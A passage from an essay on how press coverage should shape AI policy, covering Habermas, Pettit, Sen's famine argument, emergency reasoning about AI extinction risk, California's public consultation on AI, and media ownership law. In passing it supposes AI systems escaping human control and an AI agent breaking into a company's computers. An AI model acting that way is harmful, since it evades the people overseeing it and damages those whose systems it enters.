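Dewey's comparison with shoes doesn't work for extinction, because nobody can feel it in advance. A truck driver in Minnesota has no special knowledge of whether an AI system will escape human control. Lippmann's case for experts looks stronger for this risk, but experts disagree about it, and many work for AI companies. Dewey's best reply is that experts are better placed to estimate how likely the danger is, but have no special authority to say how much danger is acceptable in return for new medicines or cheaper software. Everyone who would bear the risk has a claim to help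 decide that.

### Who raises a problem and who decides it

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas used a similar division of labour in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). He compared the public sphere, the network of media, groups and conversations in which people form opinions on public matters, to a warning system with sensors. People use it to detect problems that officials have missed, propose solutions, and dramatise the problems until parliament deals with them. But public opinion binds nobody until an elected body acts on it. *Complexity, Pluralism, and the Constitutional State* quotes his view that law is "the medium for transforming communicative power into administrative power", meaning that law turns what citizens agree on through discussion into something officials can carry out.

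Carpenter retells a much older case from the Roman historian Livy that fits this model. When Romans saw how badly a creditor had treated a debtor, they complained so loudly that the Senate met, and a reform to end imprisonment for debt passed. The outcry raised the issue, but Rome's lawmaking institutions enacted the reform.

Under Habermas's model, the press may raise issues and argue for answers, but it may not make the decision. Cook objects in *The Talking Cure in Habermas's Republic* that the model may seem hopelessly idealistic, because the media would do this job only in a much more democratic system than the present one. Habermas had seen the problem himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, his early work describes how ideas became commodities as small discussion societies grew into mass audiences in the 19th century. In a later essay, he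 worried that a growing share of citizens were losing one of the conditions for forming opinions through deliberation.

If Cook is right, the model can't show that actual coverage is legitimate, but it can still help people judge a particular case. Habermas thought that an opinion made prominent by hidden money loses its credibility once people learn who paid. That is a reason to want disclosure like the one NBC added to its story about OpenAI, but not a reason to withdraw the story.

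The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the press a different justification. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that people are free only if nobody can interfere in their lives arbitrarily. Elections aren't enough to prevent this, because a majority can treat a minority badly, so citizens also need the power to contest decisions through courts, tribunals, protest and the press. Pettit compared voters to authors and people who contest laws to editors, who can send a text back with objections but can't write whatever they like.

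One objection is that people don't have equal power to contest harms from AI. Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI after her son's death, got the attention of the national press and the Senate. Someone who loses a benefit because of a software error may not know that software was involved. Since taking this power away from those who have it would help nobody, the better response is to give more people a way to object.

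Pettit also recognized that publicity can lead to bad policy. In work on criminal justice, he described a cycle in which newspapers expose a terrible crime, the public is outraged, and politicians respond with harsher sentences whether or not these work. He suggested leaving such decisions to bodies at arm's length from politicians, with parliament keeping overall control. AI policy could follow the same pattern if a frightening incident led to a rushed ban. So Pettit's theory supports the right to object loudly, but it doesn't imply that governments should adopt whatever the loudest objectors want.

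### Famines and the argument from results

Some defenders of the press care less about who has influence than about what happens without a free press. The economist Amartya Sen observed, most famously in *Development as Freedom* (1999), that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. He argued that reporters tell the government where people are starving, and that the threat of bad headlines and lost elections gives it a reason to act. China had neither protection between 1958 and 1961, when famine killed about 30 million people by Sen's estimate. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, and no newspaper could contradict them.

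In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess used data from 16 Indian states between 1958 and 1992 to test whether newspapers make governments more responsive. When food production fell by 10 percent, a state with median newspaper circulation increased public food distribution by about 1 percent, compared with about 2.3 percent for a state at the 75th percentile. Newspapers in regional languages had the clearest effect, probably because local people read them and they covered local problems. States with more newspaper readers could differ in other ways, but the study controlled for factors such as income.

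Sen's claim has exceptions or near exceptions. The political scientist Olivier Rubin has pointed to deaths from hunger under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen also admitted that India's press did much less about ordinary malnutrition, which kills slowly and rarely makes the news. Software that wrongly refuses benefits also does its harm slowly and rarely makes the news.

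The argument from results is good for AI harms that have already begun. When a chatbot endangers children or an agent breaks into a company's computers, a reporter can find victims and documents, and officials have a reason to respond before the damage spreads. The argument is weaker for extinction, because a photographer can show that people are starving, but reporters covering extinction risk mostly pass on forecasts. A government that wrongly expects a famine wastes some grain, while one that wrongly stops AI development could delay useful medicines for years. Defenders can reply that if the danger is real, false reassurance would do far more harm than a false alarm. That justifies investigating the warning, but whether to do more depends on the odds of extinction, which experts dispute.

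In the democracies Sen described, the press also relied on governments to act. Newspapers reported hunger, and officials who feared for their jobs opened relief programmes. His argument supports the view that legislatures need a free press, but not that the press can do without legislatures.

### Whether an emergency changes the answer

The emergency argument is the most serious case for letting publicity replace law:

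1. Advanced AI could soon kill a very large number of people.
2. Legislatures can't pass a law in time.
3. Public pressure can make companies stop sooner.
4. Therefore, public pressure may take the place of a law.

Public pressure on AI companies is less of a democratic problem before a law exists. If Congress has made no rule about training large models, the companies decide for themselves, so public pressure changes a decision made by a few executives, not by elected officials. Citizens who boycott or publicly criticise a company are using ordinary freedoms. The problem is more serious if a legislature has considered a measure and rejected it, because a campaign that imposes the same measure through companies overrides people whom voters can remove.

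The argument also depends on someone judging that there is an emergency. Coxon and some of his former colleagues thought there was one, while President Trump called the warnings a hoax. Editors have to choose which view to lead with, but they have no special knowledge of AI. AI companies know more, but they may benefit from a pause that also stops their rivals.

Constitutions deal with this problem by separating the people who declare an emergency from those who get extra powers, and by setting a time limit. In the Roman Republic, the consuls usually named a dictator at the Senate's request, and he could serve for no more than six months. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a modern version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written about terrorism. A legislature could approve emergency powers for a short time by a simple majority, but would need majorities of 60, 70 and eventually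 80 percent to renew them. No such safeguards apply when press coverage creates a sense of emergency, which fades when readers lose interest, even if the danger has grown.

How much would it cost to wait for elected officials? Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. Take 10 percent, and suppose the chance is the same in every six-month period. The chance in any one period is then:

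1 − 0.9^(1/20) ≈ 0.0053, or about 0.5 percent

By this estimate, a six-month debate in Congress would carry about a 1 in 200 chance of extinction, a risk no one would accept from an aeroplane. But the calculation assumes that a pause would remove the whole risk at once and that the danger is as great now as it will be in five years. Six months of debate adds much less risk if most of the danger comes later, when the systems are more powerful, but it could add much more if companies are about to take an irreversible step.

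Even the high figure supports only a temporary measure. If waiting for legislation is dangerous, publicity could push companies to delay their riskiest work, giving elected legislators time to decide whether to extend or end the delay. If a permanent halt rested only on fear of bad publicity, nobody would be responsible for deciding when to end it.

Lobbyists or a few senators sometimes keep Congress from deciding by blocking a bill. Reporters can then name the legislators responsible so voters can replace them. The American midterm elections, with every seat in the House at stake, came only eight weeks after Coxon resigned, though elections are too slow for a danger that is only weeks away.

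### Agreeing with a warning is not agreeing with a remedy

Polls after the September warnings found that most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. People can hold that view without supporting a pause, so the polls don't show consent to one.

Suppose 70 of 100 voters accept a warning about AI. Of those, 25 most want a pause, 25 want the government to approve new models before release, and 20 want companies to pay for the harm they cause. Most voters accept the warning, but no remedy is the first choice of more than a quarter of all voters. A newspaper could truthfully report that 70 percent are worried, and a campaigner could misuse that figure to claim that 70 percent support a pause.

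People can also want a remedy without accepting the warning. The senior House Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still supported a special committee on AI. Headlines and polls mostly record how many people are alarmed. A legislature can deal with this mix of views because its members have to compare specific texts, bargain over them and vote.

The press's right to argue for a particular AI policy depends on opponents having a chance to reply. An editorial calling for a pause in AI development adds one proposal to the debate. But if every outlet treats a pause as the only serious response, readers who accept the danger but prefer audits may not learn that others agree with them.

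### Other ways to set the agenda

The press looks better or worse depending on what it is compared with. Every other method also leaves someone with power over the question.

| Method | Who takes part | Who chooses the question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | Anyone who can interest an editor | Editors and their sources | Dramatic stories and rich owners have an advantage |
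| Polls | A sample of the public | Whoever pays for the poll | People answer quickly and may know little |
| Petitions | Anyone who signs | The people who write the petition | Signers needn't hear the other side |
| Lobbying | Groups with money, staff or many members | The lobbyists | Much of it happens in private |
| Citizens' forums | A small group of residents | Usually the organiser | Officials can ignore the result |

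Polls come closest to giving everyone an equal chance to be heard. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed 1,601 adults in California and found that majorities wanted safety to come before innovation and wanted the government to make companies test their most advanced systems. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put safety first. But people in a poll can answer only the questions they are asked, and they rarely have to say what they would give up for safety.

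Petitions have sometimes raised issues that a legislature refused to discuss. Carpenter describes how opponents of slavery petitioned legislatures that had assumed they couldn't or shouldn't act on slavery. Women, who couldn't vote, signed in large numbers. The US House of Representatives responded between 1836 and 1844 with a series of gag rules that set the petitions aside without debate. The 2023 open letter on pausing AI was also a kind of petition, but most people heard about it only because the press reported it.

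Lobbying can be the most effective method, since lobbyists work directly with the people who write laws. Carpenter cites research suggesting that lobbyists change which issues legislators spend time on more than how they vote. Unions lobby as well as companies. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed limits that unions had sought on using AI to dismiss, overrule or watch workers. Unions have many members and can claim to speak for them, but workers without a union have no such channel.

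Citizens' forums try to represent the public as fairly as a poll does while giving participants time to think. In a deliberative poll, as Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers* explains, researchers survey a random sample of the public, invite them to spend a weekend discussing the subject in small groups and with experts, and then survey them again. The 2023 California event wasn't about AI, but other forums have been. Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents in 2024 to discuss European AI policy. Meta held a forum with about 1,500 people from four countries in 2023 on how chatbots should behave, though the company chose the topic.

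In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and invited about 450 people to discuss fake advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. The participants made proposals, but the decision stayed with elected representatives, who passed a law that July giving advertising platforms new duties.

### Engaged California's 2026 report on AI

California modelled its programme, Engaged California, partly on Taiwan's. The state had already used it after the 2025 Los Angeles fires and to ask state employees about government efficiency. On 7 May 2026, it opened the programme to every resident for the first time (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). Residents could sign up, describe how AI affected their work and the economy, and suggest what the government should do. A smaller group, meant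 to reflect the state's workforce, would then discuss the ideas live.

The questionnaire closed on 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). The state published its report on 13 October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support:

- Hold AI companies accountable for harm they cause.
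- Protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources.
- Set rules for where and how AI can be used safely.

None of these is mainly about jobs, although the state had asked about work. One called for more openness about data centres, and another called for companies to test models for bias before release. The participants seem to have used the forum to raise problems that the organisers hadn't focused on, which a democratic agenda should allow.

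But Engaged California had only 2,706 participants on this topic, or about one in every 11,000 adults in the state. The small number matters less than the fact that they volunteered, since a random sample of that size would represent Californians well. Suppose 30 percent of adults are very worried about AI and are three times as likely as other adults to sign up. They would make up 56 percent of participants (0.9 ÷ 1.6). Choosing a smaller group at random from the volunteers would leave that share at about 56 percent, and matching the group to the workforce by age and occupation wouldn't necessarily correct the imbalance.

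Jeffery Marino, who runs the state office in charge, and Micah Weinberg, who helped design the programme, wrote in the Miami Herald's *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* that a "random and representative set of people" would take part in the live discussions, and that the results would have "democratic legitimacy". But the Governor of California had announced only that the group would reflect the state's workforce, without mentioning random selection. If its members came from the people who had signed up, the results can show which ideas those residents came to support after discussion, but not what Californians as a whole would have chosen.

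Someone also had to condense thousands of comments into three themes. Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement* reports that the state used AI to help turn the comments into recommendations. Software that groups "make companies pay" and "make companies tell us" under one heading affects the agenda, much as an editor's choice of headline does. One safeguard is to let outsiders trace each recommendation to the comments behind it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a partner in the programme, said in a commentary that the fire recovery pilot's recommendations were linked to participants' own accounts.

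The report's timing limited its influence on policy. Engaged California's *What we heard* says that the programme shapes policy "before decisions are made". But Newsom signed seven bills on data centres on 21 September (Ortiz, *Newsom clamps down on California data centers*, 2026) and new protections for workers on 30 September (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026), both before the report came out. Unions and worried voters better explain these laws, which legislators had been writing for months, though officials could have read the comments over the summer.

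The report may matter more later, because the Governor of California (2026) said in May that the results would help inform all the work under a new executive order. But this is only a promise to consider the results, and Newsom's successor can ignore it after Newsom's term ends in January 2027. The forum also needed the press to reach anyone who hadn't taken part. Newsroom America's account of the report names the governor's office as its source and includes no critics, so its readers learned about the programme largely in the words of the people who ran it.

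### Who gets to define the danger

People who argue about press influence on AI policy often disagree about what the danger is. Marino and Weinberg wrote that Californians of different generations, genders and regions disagree sharply about this. Half of San Francisco Bay Area residents said AI had already changed their career paths, while majorities elsewhere in the state said it hadn't affected their jobs. Women were much more likely than men to fear economic harm.

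Experts had defined the danger differently. In 2025, a group of academics advised Newsom on AI policy in a report that focused on the most advanced models and left out AI's effects on work and the environmental cost of data centres. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, objected that it also avoided the question of whether people could sue AI companies for injuries. A year later, participants in Engaged California named accountability and resource use among their main concerns. The experts weren't necessarily wrong, since Newsom had asked them mainly about advanced models, but a governor who read only their report would have had a different list of problems from the one the participants gave.

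Engaged California asked about work, so its results are little guide to how much residents fear extinction. A person with that fear might have mentioned it under "rules for where and how AI can be used safely" or thought it was off the subject. The news in September had the opposite bias, with extinction at the top and workplace software far below it. Neither list should determine what the legislature works on, but together they cover more than either alone.

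Organisers could reduce the problem by letting residents choose the subject of the next forum. The California Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026) would make the programme permanent. As amended in April, it would let the leaders of both legislative chambers and the governor's secretary of government operations select the topics, and would give residents no formal say. It would also bar outside funders from helping select topics, which would stop an AI company or a safety charity from buying one.

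## How media owners can be held to account

Governments can restrain bad media owners, but officials can use the same rules to intimidate good owners, whose newspapers and television stations exist partly to investigate governments. In July 2025, US regulators approved the sale of Paramount, CBS's parent company, about three weeks after Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle President Trump's lawsuit over the editing of a CBS interview. The buyer had also promised regulators an ombudsman to review complaints of bias. An ombudsman may be a good idea, but the buyer was making promises about news coverage to officials whom CBS reporters covered.

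Owners are fully accountable if people can find out what they own (disclosure), make them or their editors explain a decision (answerability), have errors put right (correction) and remove owners who abuse their power (loss of position). Hardly anyone can remove the owner of a private newspaper.

### The Hutchins Commission and press councils

The best-known plan for a responsible press without state control came from the Commission on Freedom of the Press. Henry Luce, the publisher of *Time* and *Life*, provided most of its money, and Robert Hutchins of the University of Chicago chaired it. In *A Free and Responsible Press* (1947), the commission argued that press freedom was in danger because fewer people could publish their views, and the few who could were not serving everyone else well. It wanted newspapers to explain events in context and to carry opinions that their owners disliked.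 It warned that the government would eventually step in if publishers didn't reform themselves.

The commission wanted publishers to criticise one another openly, and it wanted an independent body to report on the press every year. It also suggested that people a newspaper had wronged should be able to get a retraction or a reply without suing for damages.

Publishers objected that the 13 members, mostly professors, should not define responsibility for working journalists. This is a problem for AI coverage because a panel of experts would have disagreed in September 2026 about whether responsible newspapers should lead with extinction risk. The plan also relied on embarrassing owners, which an owner with enough readers can tolerate.

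Press councils come closest to what the commission wanted. They hear complaints against news outlets, usually under a code that the outlets have accepted. Sweden has had one since 1916. In the United States, the National News Council opened in 1973, but its only power was to publicize its findings. The *New York Times* refused to cooperate with it, and the council closed in 1984.

Britain's largest press regulator, IPSO, has more formal power. It opened in 2014, after its predecessor failed to uncover phone hacking by tabloid reporters. Publishers sign contracts that let IPSO order corrections and impose fines of up to £1 million, but in its first ten years it never fined anyone. The publishers also fund it, and *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times* never joined.

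Under IPSO's code, journalists who write about shares that they or their close families own must tell their editor. The code has no similar rule for a proprietor with a large stake in an AI company.

### Red Lion and Tornillo

Because press councils depend on publishers' consent, some reformers have wanted a legal right of reply. The US Supreme Court upheld one against broadcasters in 1969 but rejected one against newspapers in 1974.

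The broadcasting case began in 1964, when a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, aired a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) told the station to give Cook free time to respond. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld the order. More people wanted radio frequencies than could have them, so the government had to choose who got a licence. The Court held that the government could therefore require licence holders to share their airtime, because listeners' rights came before broadcasters' rights.

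The newspaper case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974). Pat Tornillo, who led a teachers' organisation, was running for the Florida legislature in 1972 when the *Miami Herald* published two editorials against him. A 1913 state law let candidates attacked by a newspaper demand a free reply as prominent as the attack, and made it a crime to refuse. The *Herald* refused, and Tornillo sued.

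The Court set out the argument for access at length. Starting a newspaper had become so expensive that critics could no longer answer one newspaper by founding another. If a few owners control a freedom that belongs to everyone, the argument went, they owe the public something like a trustee's duty. The Court then unanimously struck down the law for these reasons:

- An order to print something is a command, just like an order not to print it.
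- Replies cost money and take space from other material.
- Editors might avoid controversial subjects so that they don't have to print replies.
- Even if replies cost nothing, the law would interfere with editors' choice of what to publish.

The opinion called a responsible press desirable, but added that "like many other virtues it cannot be legislated".

The Court didn't mention *Red Lion* in *Tornillo*, and scarcity is a weak reason for treating newspapers and broadcasters differently. The *Tornillo* opinion quotes an estimate that newspapers effectively competed in only 4 percent of large American cities, so newspapers were often scarcer than radio stations. The FCC abandoned its general rule on balanced broadcasting in 1987, and in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the Court refused to apply the scarcity argument to the internet. *Tornillo* is therefore the closer precedent for AI news that people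 read online.

A right of reply could also help large companies more than individuals. If any company a newspaper criticised could demand equal space, OpenAI's press office could fill a small newspaper's pages with replies. Someone who lost benefits because of faulty software would have the same right but no staff to write a reply.

American law still puts some limits on owners. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1945 that competition law applies to the press, and people can sue over damaging falsehoods. Two of the justices in Tornillo added that the decision didn't cover laws requiring a retraction after someone proves a defamatory falsehood. None of these limits helps readers when a story is accurate but leaves out half the argument.

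### Baker's case for many owners

Governments can also limit how much of the media one owner controls, without telling anyone what to publish. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker made the fullest argument for this in *Media Concentration and Democracy* (2007). He thought a democracy should spread the power to communicate widely, for much the same reason that it gives everyone one vote. He also argued that having many owners protects against the rare disaster of someone using a media empire to gain political power, as he thought Silvio Berlusconi had done in Italy. These arguments would still hold if researchers found that large companies published good journalism.

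Suppose an owner has a 20 percent chance of suppressing a story about an AI company's failed safety tests. If five owners have the story and decide independently, the chance that all of them suppress it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. But their decisions may not be independent, and if all five license their articles to the same AI company, the chance could be much closer to 20 percent.

The economist Peter Steiner showed in 1952 why more owners may not mean more variety. Suppose 80 of 100 readers want stories about AI catastrophe and 20 want stories about welfare software. Two competing websites would both cover catastrophe, because each would get 40 readers that way and only 20 by covering welfare software. Someone who owned both sites would gain nothing by competing with herself, so she would use the second site to reach the other 20. Baker could answer that she offers this variety only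 while it suits her. Another drawback of having more owners is that small ones have less money for long investigations.

### Limits on ownership in practice

Some limits on media ownership are fixed ceilings. An American ceiling limited the share of the national audience that one company's television stations could reach. It rose from 35 to 39 percent in 2004 and didn't cover newspapers, cable channels or websites. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2020 against an Italian ceiling that had affected the French company Vivendi's stake in the broadcaster Mediaset. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, a research centre in Florence, describes the ruling as a push towards judging each merger on its own facts.

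Article 22 of the European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) requires member states to assess whether a media merger would harm the variety of news or editorial independence, separately from any competition review. The assessment must consider the parties' interests in other businesses, so an AI investor who wanted to buy a newspaper would have to expect questions about their AI investments.

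Few countries were ready when the rule took effect in August 2025. According to the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, only four had a separate assessment for all media mergers that year, and 16 looked only at economic competition. The European Commission still hadn't published the guidelines that national authorities needed.

The first major test came in Hungary. Wolters Kluwer's *When the EMFA Meets the EUMR* describes how Indamedia, a media group with close ties to the country's political leaders, bought the publisher of the most-read tabloid in October 2025. The companies were too small to require a competition review, and the media regulator declined to review the deal itself. The European Board for Media Services, which brings together national regulators, concluded in April 2026 that the deal seriously endangered media pluralism. Its opinion wasn't binding, and the sale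 had been completed more than five months earlier.

In Belgium, a merger gave the publisher Rossel sole or joint ownership of every French-language printed daily. The board expressed concern but issued no formal opinion, because it considered the case "essentially national in nature". The Belgian competition authority approved the merger with what the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom calls light conditions.

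Governments can also protect concentrated media ownership when it helps them. In 2018, owners friendly to Viktor Orbán's government gave more than 400 Hungarian outlets to one foundation, and the government exempted the merger from competition review.

All media merger rules apply only when someone buys a media company, so a publisher who already owns a newspaper can invest a billion dollars in an AI company without triggering a review.

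### What the European act makes owners disclose

Several other parts of the act apply to outlets and owners all the time:

| Article | Requirement | Applies from | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fair appointments and stable funding for public broadcasters | 8 August 2025 | National politicians still shape the broadcaster's remit and budget |
| 6(1) | Outlets publish the names of their owners and how much state advertising they receive | 8 August 2025 | Owners don't have to list their other investments |
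| 6(3) | News outlets act to protect editorial decisions and disclose conflicts of interest | 8 February 2025 | Each outlet chooses the measures it considers appropriate |

Borges's *Ownership transparency obligations under Article 6 of the European Media Freedom Act* lists avoiding conflicts of interest among the possible aims of ownership disclosure. But an owner's name reveals a conflict only to readers who already know what else that person owns. Article 6(3) goes further by requiring outlets to disclose potential conflicts, which plainly include an owner's stake in an AI company when the newspaper covers AI. However, it doesn't specify where the disclosure should appear, and the act sets no fine for outlets that ignore the requirement.

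The act also gives outlets a reason to accept outside standards. Under Article 18, an outlet can declare to a very large online platform that it is editorially independent and follows a recognised set of editorial rules, such as a press council's code. Before the platform restricts that outlet's articles for breaking the platform's terms, it normally has to explain why and give the outlet 24 hours to reply.

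Enforcement has been slow. Greece passed laws requiring outlets to disclose their owners and creating a public database, but the database hadn't launched by autumn 2026, according to *Media Capture Monitoring Report 2026* (Maragoudaki, 2026). Of the countries covered in the International Press Institute's *Assessing Media capture and EMFA Implementation in 2025*, only Finland had fully adopted the standards of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA).

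On 11 December 2025, the Commission sent Hungary a letter of formal notice, the first step towards a court case (Shelton, 2025, *EU slams Hungary over media infringement, threatens ECJ suit*). Its complaints included hidden ownership, weak merger assessments and the way the state distributed advertising (Telex, 2025, *European Commission launches infringement procedure over conditions in Hungarian media*). Hungary had already asked the Court of Justice to annul parts of the act, and that case was still open in January 2026, according to a submission by the campaign group Liberties (2026).

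Hungarian voters then changed the government. The European Federation of Journalists' *Hungary* (2026) describes rapid improvements in media freedom during the new government's first six months. The election seems to have achieved more in that time than the European procedure had, which is encouraging for Hungary but less so for people in other countries who expect the act to protect them from their own governments.

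### Public broadcasters and trusts

Public broadcasters have no private owner who could hold shares in an AI company, but they depend on politicians for money. In July 2025, the US Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting, after Trump accused the networks NPR and PBS of bias.

Other countries make this harder. In Germany, an independent commission calculates how much money public broadcasters need, and the state parliaments approve the household fee. In 2021, after one state blocked a rise of 86 cents a month, the Constitutional Court imposed it. Courts can protect a broadcaster's income only if the government obeys them.

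A trust can keep a newspaper away from politicians and private buyers. The Scott family set up the Scott Trust in 1936 to protect what is now *The Guardian*. The trust, which became a company in 2008, appoints the editor, and no shareholder can take its profits. But its directors largely choose their own successors, so readers and staff have little power over them. Journalists went on strike in December 2024 over the sale of *The Observer*, the *Guardian*'s sister newspaper, but the trust still approved the sale. Trust ownership also doesn't rule out money from AI companies, since the *Guardian*'s publisher signed a deal with OpenAI in February 2025.

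Staff ownership has similar attractions but may not last. Maragoudaki reports that a workers' cooperative owned the Greek newspaper *Efimerida ton Syntakton* until September 2025, when a shipping and oil businessman took a 51 percent stake.

Editorial charters limit what owners can do without removing them. When News Corp bought the *Wall Street Journal* in 2007, it agreed that a committee of five outsiders would have to approve the appointment or dismissal of top editors. Four months after the takeover, the managing editor resigned under pressure, and the committee learned of it only after he had agreed to leave. The oversight board planned for CNN and CBS will also have five members, and its rules should cover editors who resign under pressure. *Le Monde* has a stronger charter, which lets its journalists reject the owners' choice of director.

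### Disclosure beside the story

Readers might read a disclosure at the end of an article, but most will never look up a newspaper's owners in a database. Vox has told readers of its AI stories that its parent company has a deal with OpenAI, and that a foundation supporting some of its journalism belongs to an early investor in Anthropic. Such disclosures cost almost nothing and can cover licences and grants as well as ownership.

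American legislators probably couldn't require a disclosure notice beside each AI story. Since 1912, newspapers that use cheap periodical postage have had to publish their owners' names, and the Supreme Court upheld that rule in 1913. But in 2019 a federal appeals court blocked Maryland from making news websites publish details about buyers of political advertisements, and requiring a notice beside each AI story would interfere with editors even more directly. In the US, this kind of disclosure therefore depends mostly on newsroom policy and pressure from readers and rivals.

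Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When these advisers had to reveal this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers allowed for some of the exaggeration but not enough. The effect may be smaller in a newsroom, because journalists have professional standards that the advisers lacked, but an editor still needs to check the story even when the conflict is disclosed.

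### An AI investor's newspaper covers a safety bill

Suppose the owner of a newspaper called the *Ledger* also has $400 million of shares in an AI company. The legislature is considering a bill that would require government approval before companies release new models. If the bill cut the value of the shares by 5 percent, she would lose $20 million, which is as much as the *Ledger* earns in ten years at its current profit of $2 million a year.

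The *Ledger* reports on its front page that the bill could eliminate 20,000 jobs. It mentions in the ninth paragraph that the AI company paid for the study that produced this figure. Every quotation is accurate, and the owner never spoke to the newsroom.

| Instrument | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Limits on concentration | Nothing, unless she is buying the *Ledger* or another outlet |
| European Media Freedom Act, Article 6(1) | The *Ledger* publishes her name, but not her AI shares |
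| European Media Freedom Act, Article 6(3) | The *Ledger* takes steps to disclose the conflict, in a form it chooses |
| Press council | A correction if the headline is misleading, provided that the *Ledger* is a member |
| Public broadcaster | Impartial coverage of the bill on its own programmes, but no change at the *Ledger* |
| Editorial charter | She can't order the story or dismiss an editor who refuses to run it, but she can still cut the budget |
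| Trust | She couldn't own the newspaper, though it could still sell a licence to the AI company |
| Right of reply | Nothing in the US, because Tornillo protects the *Ledger*'s choice |
| Newsroom disclosure policy | A notice about her shares and any AI licence or grant, next to the story |

A good notice would fit in two sentences: "The *Ledger*'s owner holds shares in a company that opposes this bill. The same company paid for the study described here." An editor could also move the source of the figure to the second paragraph and ask an economist with no stake in the bill to check the figure.

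The owner is much harder to hold to account for a story the *Ledger* never publishes. If its editor decides not to investigate the AI company's failed safety tests, there is no article to correct or attach a notice to. Readers would have to rely on another newsroom, preferably one whose owner has no shares in the same company.
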